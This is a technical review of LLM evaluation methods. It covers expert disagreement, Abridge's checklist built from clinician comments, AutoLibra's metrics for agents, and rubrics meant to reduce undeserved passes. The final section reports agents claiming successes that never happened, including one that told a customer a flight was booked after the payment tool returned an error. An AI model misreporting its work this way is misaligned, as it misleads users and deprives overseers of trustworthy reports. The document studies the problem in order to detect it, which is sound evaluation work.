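A reasonable compromise is to give each criterion one owner. For example, the support lead decides what counts as a clear refusal and a lawyer decides what the law requires, so each standard stays consistent. When two people grade the same criterion, *AI Evals* recommends that they label examples separately, find the part of the rubric that caused each disagreement, add a rule or example, and regrade the affected outputs. If they still disagree, a domain expert decides and records the reason.

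Experts A and C disagree on whether a response must contain a reminder that it comes from an AI, though they would probably agree on whether a given response contains one. Jafari and colleagues want AI developers to preserve such disagreements instead of averaging them, and a team can do so by storing each expert's verdict and reason. But the company still has to decide whether its chatbot will give the reminder.

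### What disagreement means for a judge

Suppose two experts grade the same 100 replies. Expert 1 fails 20 of them. Expert 2 fails the same 20 and another 20, so the experts agree on 80 replies. A judge that copies Expert 1 perfectly would get these results:

| Compared with | Raw agreement | Sensitivity (good replies passed) | Specificity (bad replies failed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
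| Expert 2 | 80% | 100% | 50% |

This apparently perfect judge passes all 60 replies that Expert 2 considers good, but it also passes 20 of the 40 that Expert 2 considers bad. No judge could fully agree with both experts, because a pass/fail verdict on each of the 20 disputed replies matches exactly one of them. A judge's average agreement with the two experts therefore can't exceed 90%.

A judge that agrees with Expert 1 on 95% of replies follows that expert's standard more closely than Expert 2 does. This is what the team wants if Expert 1 has the final say, but it doesn't mean that 95% of the verdicts are right by anyone else's standard. The same applies to the Honeycomb judge's agreement with Carter. If a second expert graded a sample before anyone tuned the judge, the team could see how much the choice of expert matters.

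In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians, one stricter than the other, labelled 50 answers for whether they expressed appropriate uncertainty. All four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Using several judges made the verdicts more reliable but didn't make them match the clinicians' labels, because judges can make the same mistake.

### Experts' time and lost context

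A second expert adds to the expense and effort that teams already struggle with. Van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees found specialists expensive to recruit, and one said that colleagues who tested the product found the work boring. In Jafari and colleagues' study, each psychiatrist had to give 2,880 ratings. At the teaching centre, one expert could manage only two or three simulated conversations (about 15 to 20 minutes) before the repetition became tiring. The expert thought speaking would be easier than typing.

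*AI Evals* suggests having an expert think aloud for an hour while reviewing a handful of traces. The developers then learn the reasons for the expert's verdicts and which evidence the expert looks for. A team can also make outputs easier to check. For example, an assistant that writes medical reports could show the doctor the facts it has extracted, with links to the records, so that the doctor can correct them before it writes the report.

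Developers can save experts some work by finding faults that take no special knowledge to spot, such as a chatbot that gets confused when a user sends several short messages in a row. Developers are less reliable at judging whether an output serves its user. An interviewee who works on voice systems for cars described tests in which the technical staff saw a bug but the user was delighted, because the system "just did what I wanted".

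At Microsoft, privacy rules often prevented developers from reading customers' conversations, so they had to infer problems from indirect signals. *AI Evals* warns that companies also lose information when they send labelling to outside contractors, because a rubric can't include everything an expert knows about the product and its users.

One remedy is to let experts work on the pipeline directly. *LLARS* (2026) describes a shared workspace, used in research on online counselling, where experts and developers write prompts and evaluate outputs together. In interviews, six experts and three developers said it saved time and spared them from passing documents back and forth. Experts also said that trying prompts themselves gave them a sense of how to word a task.

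Experts also need a reason to share what they know. One consultant at the teaching centre joked uneasily about losing their job to the simulator while giving it "all my tips and tricks." The experts were willing to help largely because they trusted the university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial project. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts before they start whether their contributions will go into training, evaluation or the released product.

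## Abridge: clinicians' comments turned into a 25-question checklist

Experts who find grading sessions tedious may still write a sentence about an output they have to read anyway. Abridge sells software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then reviews and corrects. Each note has a star rating button and a comments field at the bottom, and Abridge says its team reads every submission. A complaint about one patient's note has to be generalized before it can be used to test other notes.

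In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) had LLMs turn clinicians' comments into yes/no questions that a judge can answer about any note. The researchers, from Abridge and the University of Chicago, started with about 22,000 visits for which a clinician had left a written comment and a rating from 1 to 5 stars. They removed comments that weren't about the note, such as those about the recording, and sorted the rest by note section. The paper gives invented examples of comments, including "Prefer past tense" (4 stars) and "Covers everything I would have wanted to see" (5 stars).

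So far the researchers have built a checklist for one section, the assessment and plan, in which the doctor records diagnoses and planned tests and treatments. About 7,700 comments concerned this section, roughly a third of the total. They went from comments to checklist in four steps:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes questions from the comments | 97 |
| LLMs merge near-duplicates and drop questions that don't suit every visit or this section | 50 |
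| The researchers drop questions that the judge can't enforce | 40 |
| A search selects the best set | 25 |

A note's checklist score is the share of questions for which the judge answers yes.

### Writing and merging the questions

The comments didn't fit into one prompt, so the researchers split them at random into eight batches of about 900 to 1,000. For each batch, GPT-4o wrote questions and listed the comments that each one addressed. The researchers instructed it to write short, general questions that each covered several comments, and to word them so that "yes" always meant the note was good. For example, complaints about missing doses would lead to a question about whether the plan includes doses.

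Asking for general questions filters out personal taste. None of the final 25 questions concerns tense, which suits a checklist that applies to every clinician's notes. But it can also filter out a preference shared by one specialty, and Zhou and colleagues suggest grouping comments by specialty in future.

Separate batches produce overlapping questions, since clinicians in all of them complain about similar things. To find the overlaps, the researchers converted each question into a vector that represents its meaning and computed the cosine similarity of each pair:

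cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and is close to 0 for unrelated texts. The researchers linked every pair of questions with a similarity of at least 0.85, a threshold they chose by inspecting the resulting groups. GPT-4o then wrote one question to replace each group of linked questions. For example, it merged two questions about whether the plan clearly separates the patient's medical problems.

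This method can merge questions that have little in common, because if question A resembles B and B resembles C, all three become one question. Zhou and colleagues concede that they haven't rigorously evaluated this step and may have lost some nuance. The method can also leave overlapping questions separate. Two of the final questions concern the accuracy of medication names and doses, so a note could lose two points for a single wrong dose. Another three concern redundant or extraneous material.

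### Questions that suit every visit

Another model, o3-mini, checked whether each question had a yes or no answer for every visit. It flagged a question about whether the plan covers all chronic conditions, since some patients have none. It also checked whether a judge could answer each question from only the visit's transcript and the assessment and plan. A question about keeping the plan separate from the history of present illness, the section on the patient's symptoms, failed because the judge would not be given the history.

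At least one such question passed the filter. The final checklist includes a question about whether medical conclusions appear in the assessment and plan instead of the history, and answering it also requires reading the history.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a yes or no for every visit excludes useful questions. For example, "Does the note give a reason for each medication change?" applies only to visits where a medication changed. A judge could answer "not applicable" for the other visits, and the score could be the share of applicable questions that the note passes.

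### The enforceability test

A question can be sensible and still be useless if the judge can't tell when a note violates it. Zhou and colleagues therefore break each criterion on purpose and see whether the judge notices. They use ACI-bench, a public dataset with 207 visit transcripts and reference notes, and test each question as follows:

1. They pick ten reference notes at random from those that pass the question.
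2. GPT-4.1 mini rewrites each note so that it fails. For a question about correct pronouns, it might change "she" to "he".
3. The judge answers the question for each rewritten note.
4. The question's enforceability score is the share of rewritten notes that the judge fails.

The researchers dropped the 10 of 50 questions that scored below 0.7, including one about avoiding unnecessary and speculative language. The other 40 averaged 0.93.

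The score resembles specificity, except that an LLM created the bad outputs and no expert confirmed that they are bad. The test therefore takes no expert time, and a team can run it on every candidate question.

But a low score could mean either that the judge missed the fault or that GPT-4.1 mini didn't introduce one. Zhou and colleagues did not verify the rewrites, so they may have dropped the question about speculative language only because the rewritten notes weren't speculative.

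A high score doesn't prove much either. A judge that detects a wrong pronoun throughout a note may miss one that appears once, and real faults are often less obvious than those introduced deliberately. With only ten notes, a score of 7 also has a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 89%.

The test also can't detect false alarms, since every rewritten note is supposed to fail. According to Forus' *How we evaluate our LLM judge*, LLM judges tend to flag correct answers. Forus generates answers to insurers' questions about patients' medical histories, and each unnecessary flag can delay a patient's medication. A team could extend the enforceability test by making harmless changes to notes, such as replacing a word with a synonym, and requiring the judge's answer to stay yes.

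### Choosing 25 questions from 40

To select the final set, the researchers give each possible set of questions a score:

Score = αC + (1 − α)D − λk

- C is feedback coverage, the share of comments that at least one question addresses. An LLM reads each comment alongside the questions and lists those that cover it.
- D is diversity. For each pair of questions, the researchers divide the number of comments that both cover by the number that at least one covers. This is the pair's Jaccard similarity, and D is one minus the average over all pairs.
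- k is the number of questions.
- α sets the balance between coverage and diversity, and λ is the penalty for each question. The researchers used α = 0.5 and λ = 0.0005.

The appendix instead defines C as the total number of matches divided by the number of comments. That would count a comment twice if two questions covered it, so C could exceed 1. The definition above comes from the main text and fits the reported figures.

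Suppose there are ten comments and three candidate questions:

| Question | Comments covered |
|---|---|
| P: Does the plan include every problem discussed? | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Q: Is the plan detailed enough? | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| R: Are the doses correct? | 8, 9 |

P and Q together cover eight of the ten comments, so C is 0.8. They share four of those eight, so D is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. The score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.0005 × 2 = 0.649. The other sets work out as follows:

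| Set | Coverage | Diversity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.649 |
| P and R | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.899 |
| Q and R | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.778 |
| P, Q and R | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.841 |

P and R are the best choice because they don't overlap. Adding Q would cover comment 7, which neither addresses, but would lower diversity more than it would raise coverage.

Forty candidate questions can form too many sets to test every one, so the researchers used beam search, which builds sets one question at a time and keeps only the most promising sets at each size. They found the best balance at 25 questions.

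The formula favours common complaints over dangerous ones. If diversity stays the same, an extra question must raise coverage by more than 0.001, or about eight of the 7,700 comments, to outweigh the penalty. A question that covered only five more comments, all reporting a diagnosis on the wrong side of the body, would be left out. A team should add such questions by hand or give serious complaints more weight.

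The checklist score also counts all questions equally, so a wrong dose lowers it no more than a missing summary of treatment goals does. Zhou and colleagues suggest weighting the questions, and other researchers have learned such weights from data (see the section on Salesforce and PromptOps).

A larger problem is that coverage doesn't measure whether the judge catches bad notes. SPADE runs each assertion on actual outputs and counts the bad ones it flags, but Zhou and colleagues count a complaint as covered if an LLM labels a question as being about the same topic. "Is the plan comprehensive?" therefore covers a complaint about a missing diagnosis even if the judge would have passed that note. They didn't run the judge on the notes that clinicians complained about to see whether it fails them on the matching questions.

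### What the comments added

For comparison, GPT-4o wrote ten questions without seeing any comments. They mostly check whether the note includes specific items, such as a diagnosis for each problem, the evidence for it, a follow-up date or the risks of the treatment.

The feedback checklist includes much of this, but also covers faults that its users had run into:

- repeated statements
- parts of the patient's history copied into the plan
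- a patient's remark recorded as the doctor's recommendation, or the reverse
- wording that leaves it unclear who will do something

A note could pass all ten other questions and still have every one of these faults. This is a good argument for using feedback, and it doesn't depend on the paper's statistics.

The feedback checklist also has gaps, such as the lack of a question about the risks and benefits of treatment, which the other list includes. Zhou and colleagues concede that a checklist derived from feedback may miss anything that users don't mention. Tests derived from prompt edits have the same weakness. A team could reduce these gaps by combining both lists and having a domain expert edit the result.

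The paper's numerical comparison favours the feedback checklist on nearly every measure:

| Measure | With feedback (25 questions) | Without feedback (10 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback coverage | 0.988 | 0.978 |
| Diversity | 0.917 | 0.897 |
| Average enforceability | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy in predicting star ratings | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Macro F1 in predicting star ratings | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Average response to damaged notes | 2.30 | 0.91 |
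| Higher scores for notes that experts preferred | Significant | Not significant |

But the checklists differ in length as well as in their use of feedback. Zhou and colleagues don't report results for 25 questions written without comments, or for the best ten questions written with them. Either comparison would have shown how much of the advantage comes from the comments.

### Coverage and star ratings

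The 25 questions cover one percentage point more of the comments, or about 77 out of 7,700. This is unsurprising, since the researchers selected them partly for their coverage. It is more striking that ten generic questions cover almost 98% of the comments, although none of them deals with repetition or confused attribution. Either few clinicians complain about these faults or, more likely, the LLM matches comments to questions loosely. Either way, coverage is too close to its maximum to distinguish a good checklist from a mediocre one.

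The star-rating test looks more impressive. The researchers trained a logistic regression to tell 1,113 one-star comments from 680 five-star comments, based on which checklist questions each comment addressed. Logistic regression is a simple model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

A model that always predicts one star would be right 62% of the time (1,113/1,793), the same accuracy as the checklist written without feedback. That checklist's macro F1 of 0.43 is only slightly better than the 0.38 such a model would get. The feedback checklist's 70% accuracy is probably a real improvement over always predicting one star, because its 95% confidence interval is roughly 65% to 75%, given about 359 comments in the test set.

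However, the model predicts ratings from clinicians' comments, without using the notes. Its success shows that what a clinician comments on is related to the rating. Perhaps people who mention redundancy are usually annoyed. In practice, nobody needs this prediction, because comments and ratings arrive together. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the feedback checklist is better aligned with the notes' ratings, but to show this they would have to score the rated notes with the checklist and compare the scores with the star ratings. They also left out ratings of two to four stars, which would be harder to predict.

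### Damaged notes

The researchers also damaged reference notes in several ways and measured how far their scores fell on each checklist. This tests a whole checklist at once, unlike the enforceability test, which checks each question separately.

| Change | Notes |
|---|---|
| Delete random sentences | 207 |
| Remove a whole section | 207 |
| Repeat random sentences | 207 |
| Shuffle sentences within each section | 207 |
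| Move sentences between sections | 207 |
| Insert irrelevant sentences, for example from other notes | 207 |
| Add incorrect or unsupported information | 67 |
| Introduce unrelated subjects | 67 |
| Make the wording vague, confusing or incomplete | 67 |
| Remove steps from the plan | 67 |
| Paraphrase the section | 67 |

The average fall was 2.30 for the feedback checklist and 0.91 for the other checklist. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives a unit. The paper defines a checklist score as a proportion, which can't fall by more than 1, so 2.30 can't be a fall in that proportion.

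The figures most likely count questions, since the paper gives "7 / 10" as an example of a score. In that case, damaging a note made it fail an average of 2.30 more of the 25 questions on the feedback checklist (9.2%) and 0.91 more of the 10 questions on the other checklist (9.1%). The feedback checklist's score would then fall further only because it has more questions. If the figures are percentage points instead, the feedback checklist is more sensitive to damage, but its score fell by an average of only 2.3 points out of 100.

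The types of damage each checklist detects are better evidence. Repeating sentences in a note significantly lowered its score on the feedback checklist but not on the generic one, because the generic questions ask whether the note contains items such as a diagnosis, and repeating a sentence doesn't remove them. The paper is inconsistent about what else the generic checklist missed, mentioning shuffled sentences in one passage and irrelevant ones in another.

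Paraphrasing is a strange choice for this test. A good paraphrase keeps the content, so the score should stay the same, but the researchers count any fall as a success. They report that the feedback checklist's score fell significantly for every kind of change, including paraphrasing. Either the paraphrases lost important details or the judge lowered the score for harmless rewording, which is the kind of false alarm that worries Forus. Harmless paraphrases would have been better used as a control, with no expected fall in the score.

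### Pairs of notes ranked by experts

The most relevant test is the only one in the paper that compares checklist scores with people's opinions of the same notes. It used 109 pairs of assessment-and-plan sections for which at least two clinical experts at Abridge had agreed on the better version. The preferred versions scored significantly higher on the feedback checklist (p ≤ 0.05), but not on the other one.

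Zhou and colleagues don't report how often the preferred version had the higher score. A small average difference can be statistically significant even if the checklist often gives the less preferred version the higher score. They also didn't test whether the two checklists differed significantly.

Length could also matter, because random errors in the judge's answers tend to cancel out over more questions. If the questions on both lists were equally informative and their errors were independent, going from 10 questions to 25 would multiply the test statistic by √2.5, or about 1.6. With 109 pairs, that would be enough to lower a p-value from 0.20 to 0.04. The actual effect of length is probably smaller because several of the 25 questions overlap.

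The pairs may also be easier to judge than typical cases. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge poor agreement between raters, and requiring two raters to agree removes some of the hardest pairs.

No practising clinicians have yet used the checklist to evaluate notes, though the researchers plan to try this. They also say it needs further validation before any clinical use. For now, it is best seen as a well-informed draft. A domain expert could edit it and grade some notes on each question, and the team could then use those grades to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity per question.

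### Later work on feedback

Abridge has since described a broader evaluation process. It collects star ratings and reports of specific errors, and learns from the edits clinicians make to its notes. Its staff break feedback into separate points and sort them into more than 50 categories of error. The company checks LLM judges against clinicians' annotations, then uses them to assess thousands of notes a day. Before releasing a change, Abridge has physicians compare outputs without knowing which system wrote them.

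Abridge now says no fixed set of evals is enough, because the company and its clinicians keep identifying new aspects of quality. The checklist in the 2025 study did not update automatically as comments came in, a limitation Zhou and colleagues noted.

Two of the researchers later tried the method on another subject. Zhou and Tan (2026), in *AutoChecklist*, present a software library that includes it alongside several other ways to generate checklists. They compared four approaches on 100 replies that authors had written to reviewers of their scientific papers:

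| Source of the questions | Correlation with the reviewer's rating | AUC for whether the rating changed |
|---|---|---|
| The individual case | 0.253 | 0.587 |
| Contrasts between better and worse replies | 0.219 | 0.531 |
| Qualities defined in advance | 0.267 | 0.668 |
| Reviewers' comments | 0.192 | 0.630 |

The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen reply that changed the reviewer's rating above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the last two methods listed predicted such changes significantly.

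The comment-based checklist had the lowest correlation with ratings, but the differences are too small to rank the methods. With 100 replies, a correlation must reach about 0.197 to be significant, so 0.192 falls just short. The more informative result is that questions from comments did no better on either measure than questions from qualities defined in advance. The Abridge study did not compare its checklist with such a carefully designed alternative. But the test put the comment-based method at a disadvantage, because its 1,000 comments were criticisms of papers and the checklist had to grade the authors' replies.

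Zhou and Tan cite a 2025 study by Furuhashi and colleagues, which found that checklists are not consistently useful, so a checklist may not always be worth the effort, whatever its source.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a method that starts with experts' comments on particular passages and refines the criteria by checking whether they lead to comments that match the experts'. This is closer to the test missing from the Abridge study, because a judge's objection is easier to compare with a complaint about a specific passage than with a general remark about the whole note. Abridge could use clinicians' edits for the same purpose. If a doctor corrects a dose, the original note should fail the question about doses and the corrected note should pass.

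## AutoLibra: comments on agents turned into metrics

An agent is an LLM pipeline in which the model repeatedly chooses its own next step, for example when clicking through a website. Comments on agents rarely show exactly where a run went wrong, the way a doctor's correction to a dose shows the error in a note. Someone who watches a long run may write one sentence about it, and that sentence is of little use to a judge without information about which steps it refers to.

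*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026) uses LLMs to turn comments on agents into metrics. It ties each comment to something the agent did, then groups similar behaviour into metrics. Each metric is a criterion with a definition and lists of good and bad behaviour. The method then checks whether a judge using these metrics identifies the same behaviour that people commented on.

### From a comment to a metric

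In one task, a web agent had to compare the prices and chips of the iPhone 14 Pro and iPhone 15 Pro. The agent opened the iPhone tab and clicked on the iPhone 16 Pro Max. A human reviewer commented that the agent had not used the drop-down menu to choose an iPhone 14 or 15.

GPT-4o reads the comment together with the trace and splits it into separate points, usually one or two. Each point has three parts:

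- **Behaviour:** the agent selected the iPhone 16 Pro Max.
- **Feedback:** it did not select the iPhone 14 or 15 named in the task.
- **Sign:** negative.

A comment can contain both praise and criticism. One reviewer noted that an agent had searched correctly for climbing gear but hadn't sorted the results by price. This comment became one positive and one negative point.

Another model, o3-mini, then groups the points from all the runs. The iPhone comment goes into a metric called Element Interaction Accuracy, which covers whether the agent uses the right links, buttons and text boxes. Its examples of good behaviour include using a search bar to find news about Brexit and using a filter to find audio datasets. Praise and criticism of the same kind of behaviour go into one metric, so a complaint that an agent froze is grouped with a compliment on how quickly another responded.

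The researchers prompt o3-mini to group only very similar behaviour, but not to tie a metric to a single website, since a metric about choosing the right iPhone would be useless on a recipe site. They had first tried grouping the points by vectors that represent the points' meaning, as Abridge did with its checklist questions, but this mostly grouped them by task instead of behaviour.

### Checking the metrics against the comments

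A judge rates each run on each metric as +1, −1 or not applicable. A metric's score is the share of +1 ratings among the runs it applies to. The "not applicable" rating lets AutoLibra keep metrics that apply only to some runs, such as one about search terms, whereas Abridge had to drop such questions.

GPT-4o then looks for the rating that best matches each point in people's comments. It can match positive points only to positive ratings, and negative points only to negative ones. Two measures follow:

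coverage = points that match a rating / all points

redundancy = ratings that match no point / all +1 and −1 ratings

In one run, an agent asked to find and save a recipe with chicken and quinoa saved a slow-cooked chicken stew. The reviewer said that the recipe lacked the required ingredients and that the agent had found it efficiently. The judge gave four ratings. One, that the recipe was wrong without quinoa, matched the complaint. None matched the praise, because the judge had marked the efficiency metric as not applicable. With one of the reviewer's two points matched, coverage is 1/2. The other three ratings, on the search query, the buttons and the choice of recipe, matched neither point, so redundancy is 3/4.

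This coverage is stricter than Abridge's, because the judge also has to reach the same verdict as the reviewer on the same run.

To choose the number of metrics, AutoLibra generates 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics each. It keeps the sets whose coverage is within one percentage point of the best and selects the least redundant one. It then repeats the search around that set's size until the results settle, normally within three rounds.

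### Is redundancy a fault?

Despite the name, a redundant rating isn't necessarily useless, because people don't write down everything they notice. For example, someone who sees an agent save the wrong recipe probably won't mention that it typed the search correctly.

High redundancy is also nearly unavoidable. Each point matches at most one rating, so if eight metrics apply to a run and the comment makes two points, at least six of the eight ratings are redundant, even if they are accurate. On WebVoyager, the set of web-browsing tasks that includes the iPhone example, coverage was 82% and redundancy 75%, which means about 3.3 ratings for every point people made, if no two points share a rating.

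Most of the unmatched ratings on WebVoyager were probably accurate remarks that no one had made. Human reviewers checked a sample of 40 of the judge's results there and found all of them correct.

Redundancy also counts two real problems, duplicate ratings and false ones. Two of the four ratings of the stew, for example, concern the same bad choice of recipe. A false rating on something the reviewer didn't mention raises redundancy as much as a true one does. A team could find duplicates by looking for metrics that nearly always receive the same rating, and false ratings by showing the reviewer a sample of the unmatched ones.

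Using redundancy to choose between metric sets with equal coverage does little harm and keeps the list short, but high redundancy would be a poor reason to delete a metric from a regression suite. A metric for "does not reveal personal data" would get +1 on almost every run, and no user would praise the agent for it. It would therefore count as almost entirely redundant, even though it is one of the tests a company most needs to keep.

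### How well the metrics match people's comments

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on four sets of agent tasks. Coverage stopped rising at 6 to 10 metrics. The best coverage was 88% on the two sets of web tasks and 60% on Sotopia, where agents act out social situations such as negotiations. Zhu and colleagues attributed the lower figure to the variety of Sotopia's tasks. Coverage was less than 5% lower on comments that were not used to create the metrics.

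Removing the examples of behaviour reduced coverage by up to 30%, with the largest drop on CoGym, where an agent and a person work together on tasks such as planning a trip. This is better evidence for worked examples than *ResearchRubrics* offers, though coverage measures matches with comments, not agreement with an expert's verdicts.

Reviewers also checked three of the LLMs' steps by hand, with 40 samples for each step on each of five datasets:

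| Step | Fully correct, average | Range across datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Tying comments to behaviour | 95% | 93–98% |
| Rating runs on the metrics | 92% | 85–100% |
| Matching ratings to comments | 90% | 83–98% |

Errors in these steps accumulate, so all three steps are right about 79% of the time if the errors are independent. The researchers did not check how the points were grouped into metrics, because going through more than 400 points would have taken too long. They treat good coverage as indirect evidence that the grouping works.

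AutoLibra's metrics are often more specific than the categories experts had devised for the same tasks. WebVoyager attributes 44% of its agent's failures to getting stuck while navigating. AutoLibra has separate metrics for failing to recover from an error, repeating actions, going to the wrong place and handling access barriers, and a developer would fix each of these differently. But none of its metrics corresponds to the 25% of failures that WebVoyager attributes to misreading the page visually. AutoLibra's reviewers saw each run as text, without screenshots, so they could hardly have commented on these failures. On Sotopia, AutoLibra missed two of the experts' categories, relationships and social rules, because such behaviour was rare.

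### Adding metrics without changing old ones

As an agent improves, it starts to fail in new ways. For example, an agent that wanders at random never gets far enough to make a planning mistake. AutoLibra therefore repeats the process on new runs. The LLM that groups the points receives the existing metrics, with instructions to keep their definitions unchanged, add new examples where they fit, and create a new metric only if necessary.

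The researchers tried this on Baba Is AI, a text version of a puzzle game in which the player pushes word blocks to change the rules. Breaking up the sentence "wall is stop" lets the player walk through walls. The first round of comments produced four metrics, including whether the agent recognizes what it must do to win. The next three rounds added three, one and one. The last metric was about not pushing against things that can't move. Coverage rose from 65% to 92%, while redundancy began and ended near 59%.

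Zhu and colleagues compare this to keeping old unit tests as software grows. Starting over each round did not reduce coverage, but they kept the old definitions for consistency. With fixed definitions, a team can see whether a new prompt has made the agent worse at something it used to do well.

The scores are still not strictly comparable, because the judge relies heavily on the examples, which change even if the definitions don't. A team that adds examples should rerun the judge on the old traces before comparing scores. Fixed definitions also don't allow for criteria drift, so when an expert's standard changes, the team should update the definition and record it as a new version.

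### Whether the metrics improve agents

In the first version of their paper *AutoLibra* (2025), Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues used the metrics to improve two agents over three rounds, with 18 commented runs per round. Each comment took less than five minutes to write, so a round needed less than an hour and a half of a person's time.

For the puzzle game, two of the researchers rewrote the prompt of a GPT-4o agent to raise its scores on the metrics, ignoring its success rate. For web browsing, they fine-tuned a small Llama model on the 10% of its sampled runs that scored highest on the metrics.

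| Round | Game: metric score | Game: success | Web: metric score | Web: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15.8% | 33.3% | 45.9% | 34.8% |
| 1 | 28.2% | 40.0% | 53.8% | 35.5% |
| 2 | 40.7% | 44.4% | 61.3% | 38.1% |
| 3 | 56.7% | 52.7% | 69.9% | 39.7% |

Success rose by about 19 percentage points on the game and 5 on the web tasks. The game comments came from 6 of the 40 levels, and the agent improved as much on the rest, so the gain doesn't come only from memorizing levels.

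On the web tasks, however, the metric score rose by 24 points and success by only 5. A team watching only the metrics would have greatly overestimated how fast its agent was improving.

The metrics' contribution to the game result is harder to judge. By the third round, the prompt explained how blocks move, included a worked solution and gave positions as coordinates. Two people who had spent hours watching the agent fail might have written much the same prompt from the comments alone. Nobody rewrote prompts with the success rate as the target, so the game experiment does not test the claim in the paper's summary that the metrics are better targets for prompt writing. In the web experiment, which did include a comparison, selecting training runs with a judge that checked only whether the agent had reached its goal brought no significant improvement.

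Prompts written to raise a metric can also overfit the sampled tasks. In MiniHack, a dungeon game, the researchers told the agent that the exit was always to the east. That was true of the corridor level they had used, but the instruction failed in other corridor levels, where the exit could be to the west.

The 2026 version leaves the web experiment out of its main text. In the game experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash now revises its own prompt instead of relying on human prompt writers. It also plays the game and derives the metrics from people's comments. The researchers again report a gain of about 20%, though success dipped in the third round, when the agent began to overthink. This supports the metrics more directly than the first experiment did, but the researchers still report no run in which the model revised its prompt from the raw comments.

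### Who wrote the comments

The comments on 197 CoGym runs came from the people who had used the agent. Five of the paper's authors, who knew what the method needed, wrote all the others. Their instructions were to name the specific behaviour they found good or bad and to avoid general remarks such as "The agent is good at solving the task".

Many of the shop's customers would say only that the assistant was useless, which gives GPT-4o nothing to tie to a step. The CoGym results show that the method can work with users' comments, but those users were taking part in a study. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how the annotators' experience affects the metrics, and that the metrics may reflect biases of the LLMs that generate them.

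Each run also received only one comment, written after the run ended. The researchers suggest letting people comment on individual steps as they happen, which would remove much of the guesswork about steps.

### When users leave only a rating

Many products collect a thumbs up or down and no explanation. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, start from such ratings. An LLM proposes criteria from a description of the task, and a search step picks the most relevant of these along with some from a bank of 48 existing metrics. The method then scores the rated outputs on up to 30 candidates and looks for the weighted sum that varies most closely with people's ratings:

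w* = arg max cov(Xw, y)², where w has length 1

Here X holds the candidates' standardized scores, y holds the ratings and w holds the weights. The method keeps the five candidates with the largest weights, but drops any LLM-written criterion with a negative weight. Each weight is proportional to the candidate's own covariance with the ratings, so the method doesn't penalize duplicates and could keep five versions of "is concise".

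About 80 rated outputs were enough, as more brought little improvement. Ryan and colleagues measured success by Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. On the product descriptions from the EvalGen study, with Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics' agreement with people was modest at 0.382, but higher than an ordinary LLM judge's 0.272. The paper reports its largest improvement as 33.4%, although these two figures imply 40%.

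The results for agents are less stable. On CoGym's travel plans, with only 37 outputs to learn from, AutoMetrics scored 0.365 with Qwen3-32B but −0.034 with GPT-4o-mini. A plain judge using GPT-4o-mini scored 0.199.

A second test used τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which code checks the final state of the database. An automatic optimizer rewrote an airline agent's prompt to score well on three metrics from AutoMetrics, and success on 25 new tasks rose from 60% to 72%. Optimizing for the true outcome gave 68%, but the difference between the two methods is not meaningful with so few tasks. AutoMetrics had learned its weights from the true outcomes of 200 earlier runs, so a team would still need a reliable way to label some runs.

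A team with no feedback can have an LLM write criteria from the task description, as *AdaRubric* (2026) does. People rated the relevance of its criteria at 4.3 out of 5, but a relevance rating doesn't show whether any criteria are missing, and an LLM can miss some. Abridge's clinicians, for example, complained about faults that GPT-4o's questions didn't cover.

### Undeserved passes

An agent may report a success that never happened, and this can mislead the judge scoring it. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, found 143 positive scores that the record of the run did not support. In many of these cases, the judge had counted plausible text as completed action. The count is approximate because the auditor was also an LLM.

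*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows why a judge needs to see the agent's steps. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk, including four kinds of fault that leave the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, but it flagged the clean versions just as often because the text it saw was identical. When the same model checked each step, it caught every one of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs. Real traces are messier than a scripted simulation, but there too a judge can't detect a fault that leaves no sign in the text it reads.

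In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce undeserved passes by improving the judge's rubric. They first have the judge apply a general rubric to agent runs with known outcomes. They then give an LLM the runs that the judge got wrong, along with the right answers, and have it rewrite the rubric. They keep the version whose verdicts best match the outcomes of a separate set of runs. For τ-bench, the final rubric had five criteria, such as whether the agent completed the request and whether its tool calls returned errors.

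On 62 new runs, of which 52 had failed, the results were:

| Rubric | Failed runs passed | Successful runs failed | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 9 of 52 | 8 of 10 | 83% | 20% |
| Rewritten | 6 of 52 | 8 of 10 | 88% | 20% |

Quinn and colleagues say the new rubric gives undeserved passes "roughly half as often", but the number fell from 9 to 6, which is a drop of a third. They concede that the improvement in overall agreement is not statistically significant (p = 0.248) and present the drop in undeserved passes as the real finding. But the two judges disagreed on only three runs, which account for both results and are too few to establish either. On a second benchmark, about online shopping, undeserved passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47.

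The researchers argue that an undeserved pass is worse than an undeserved fail, because a pass releases a broken agent while a fail only requires another attempt. That is often true, but a judge can avoid every undeserved pass by failing every run, and this one failed 8 of the 10 successful runs under either rubric. It was also a small model, with 7 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might gain more or less from the same procedure.

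In one of the three runs, the booking tool returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that it had booked the flight. The run passed under the general rubric but failed under the rewritten one. An assertion in code could catch this fault without an LLM judge.

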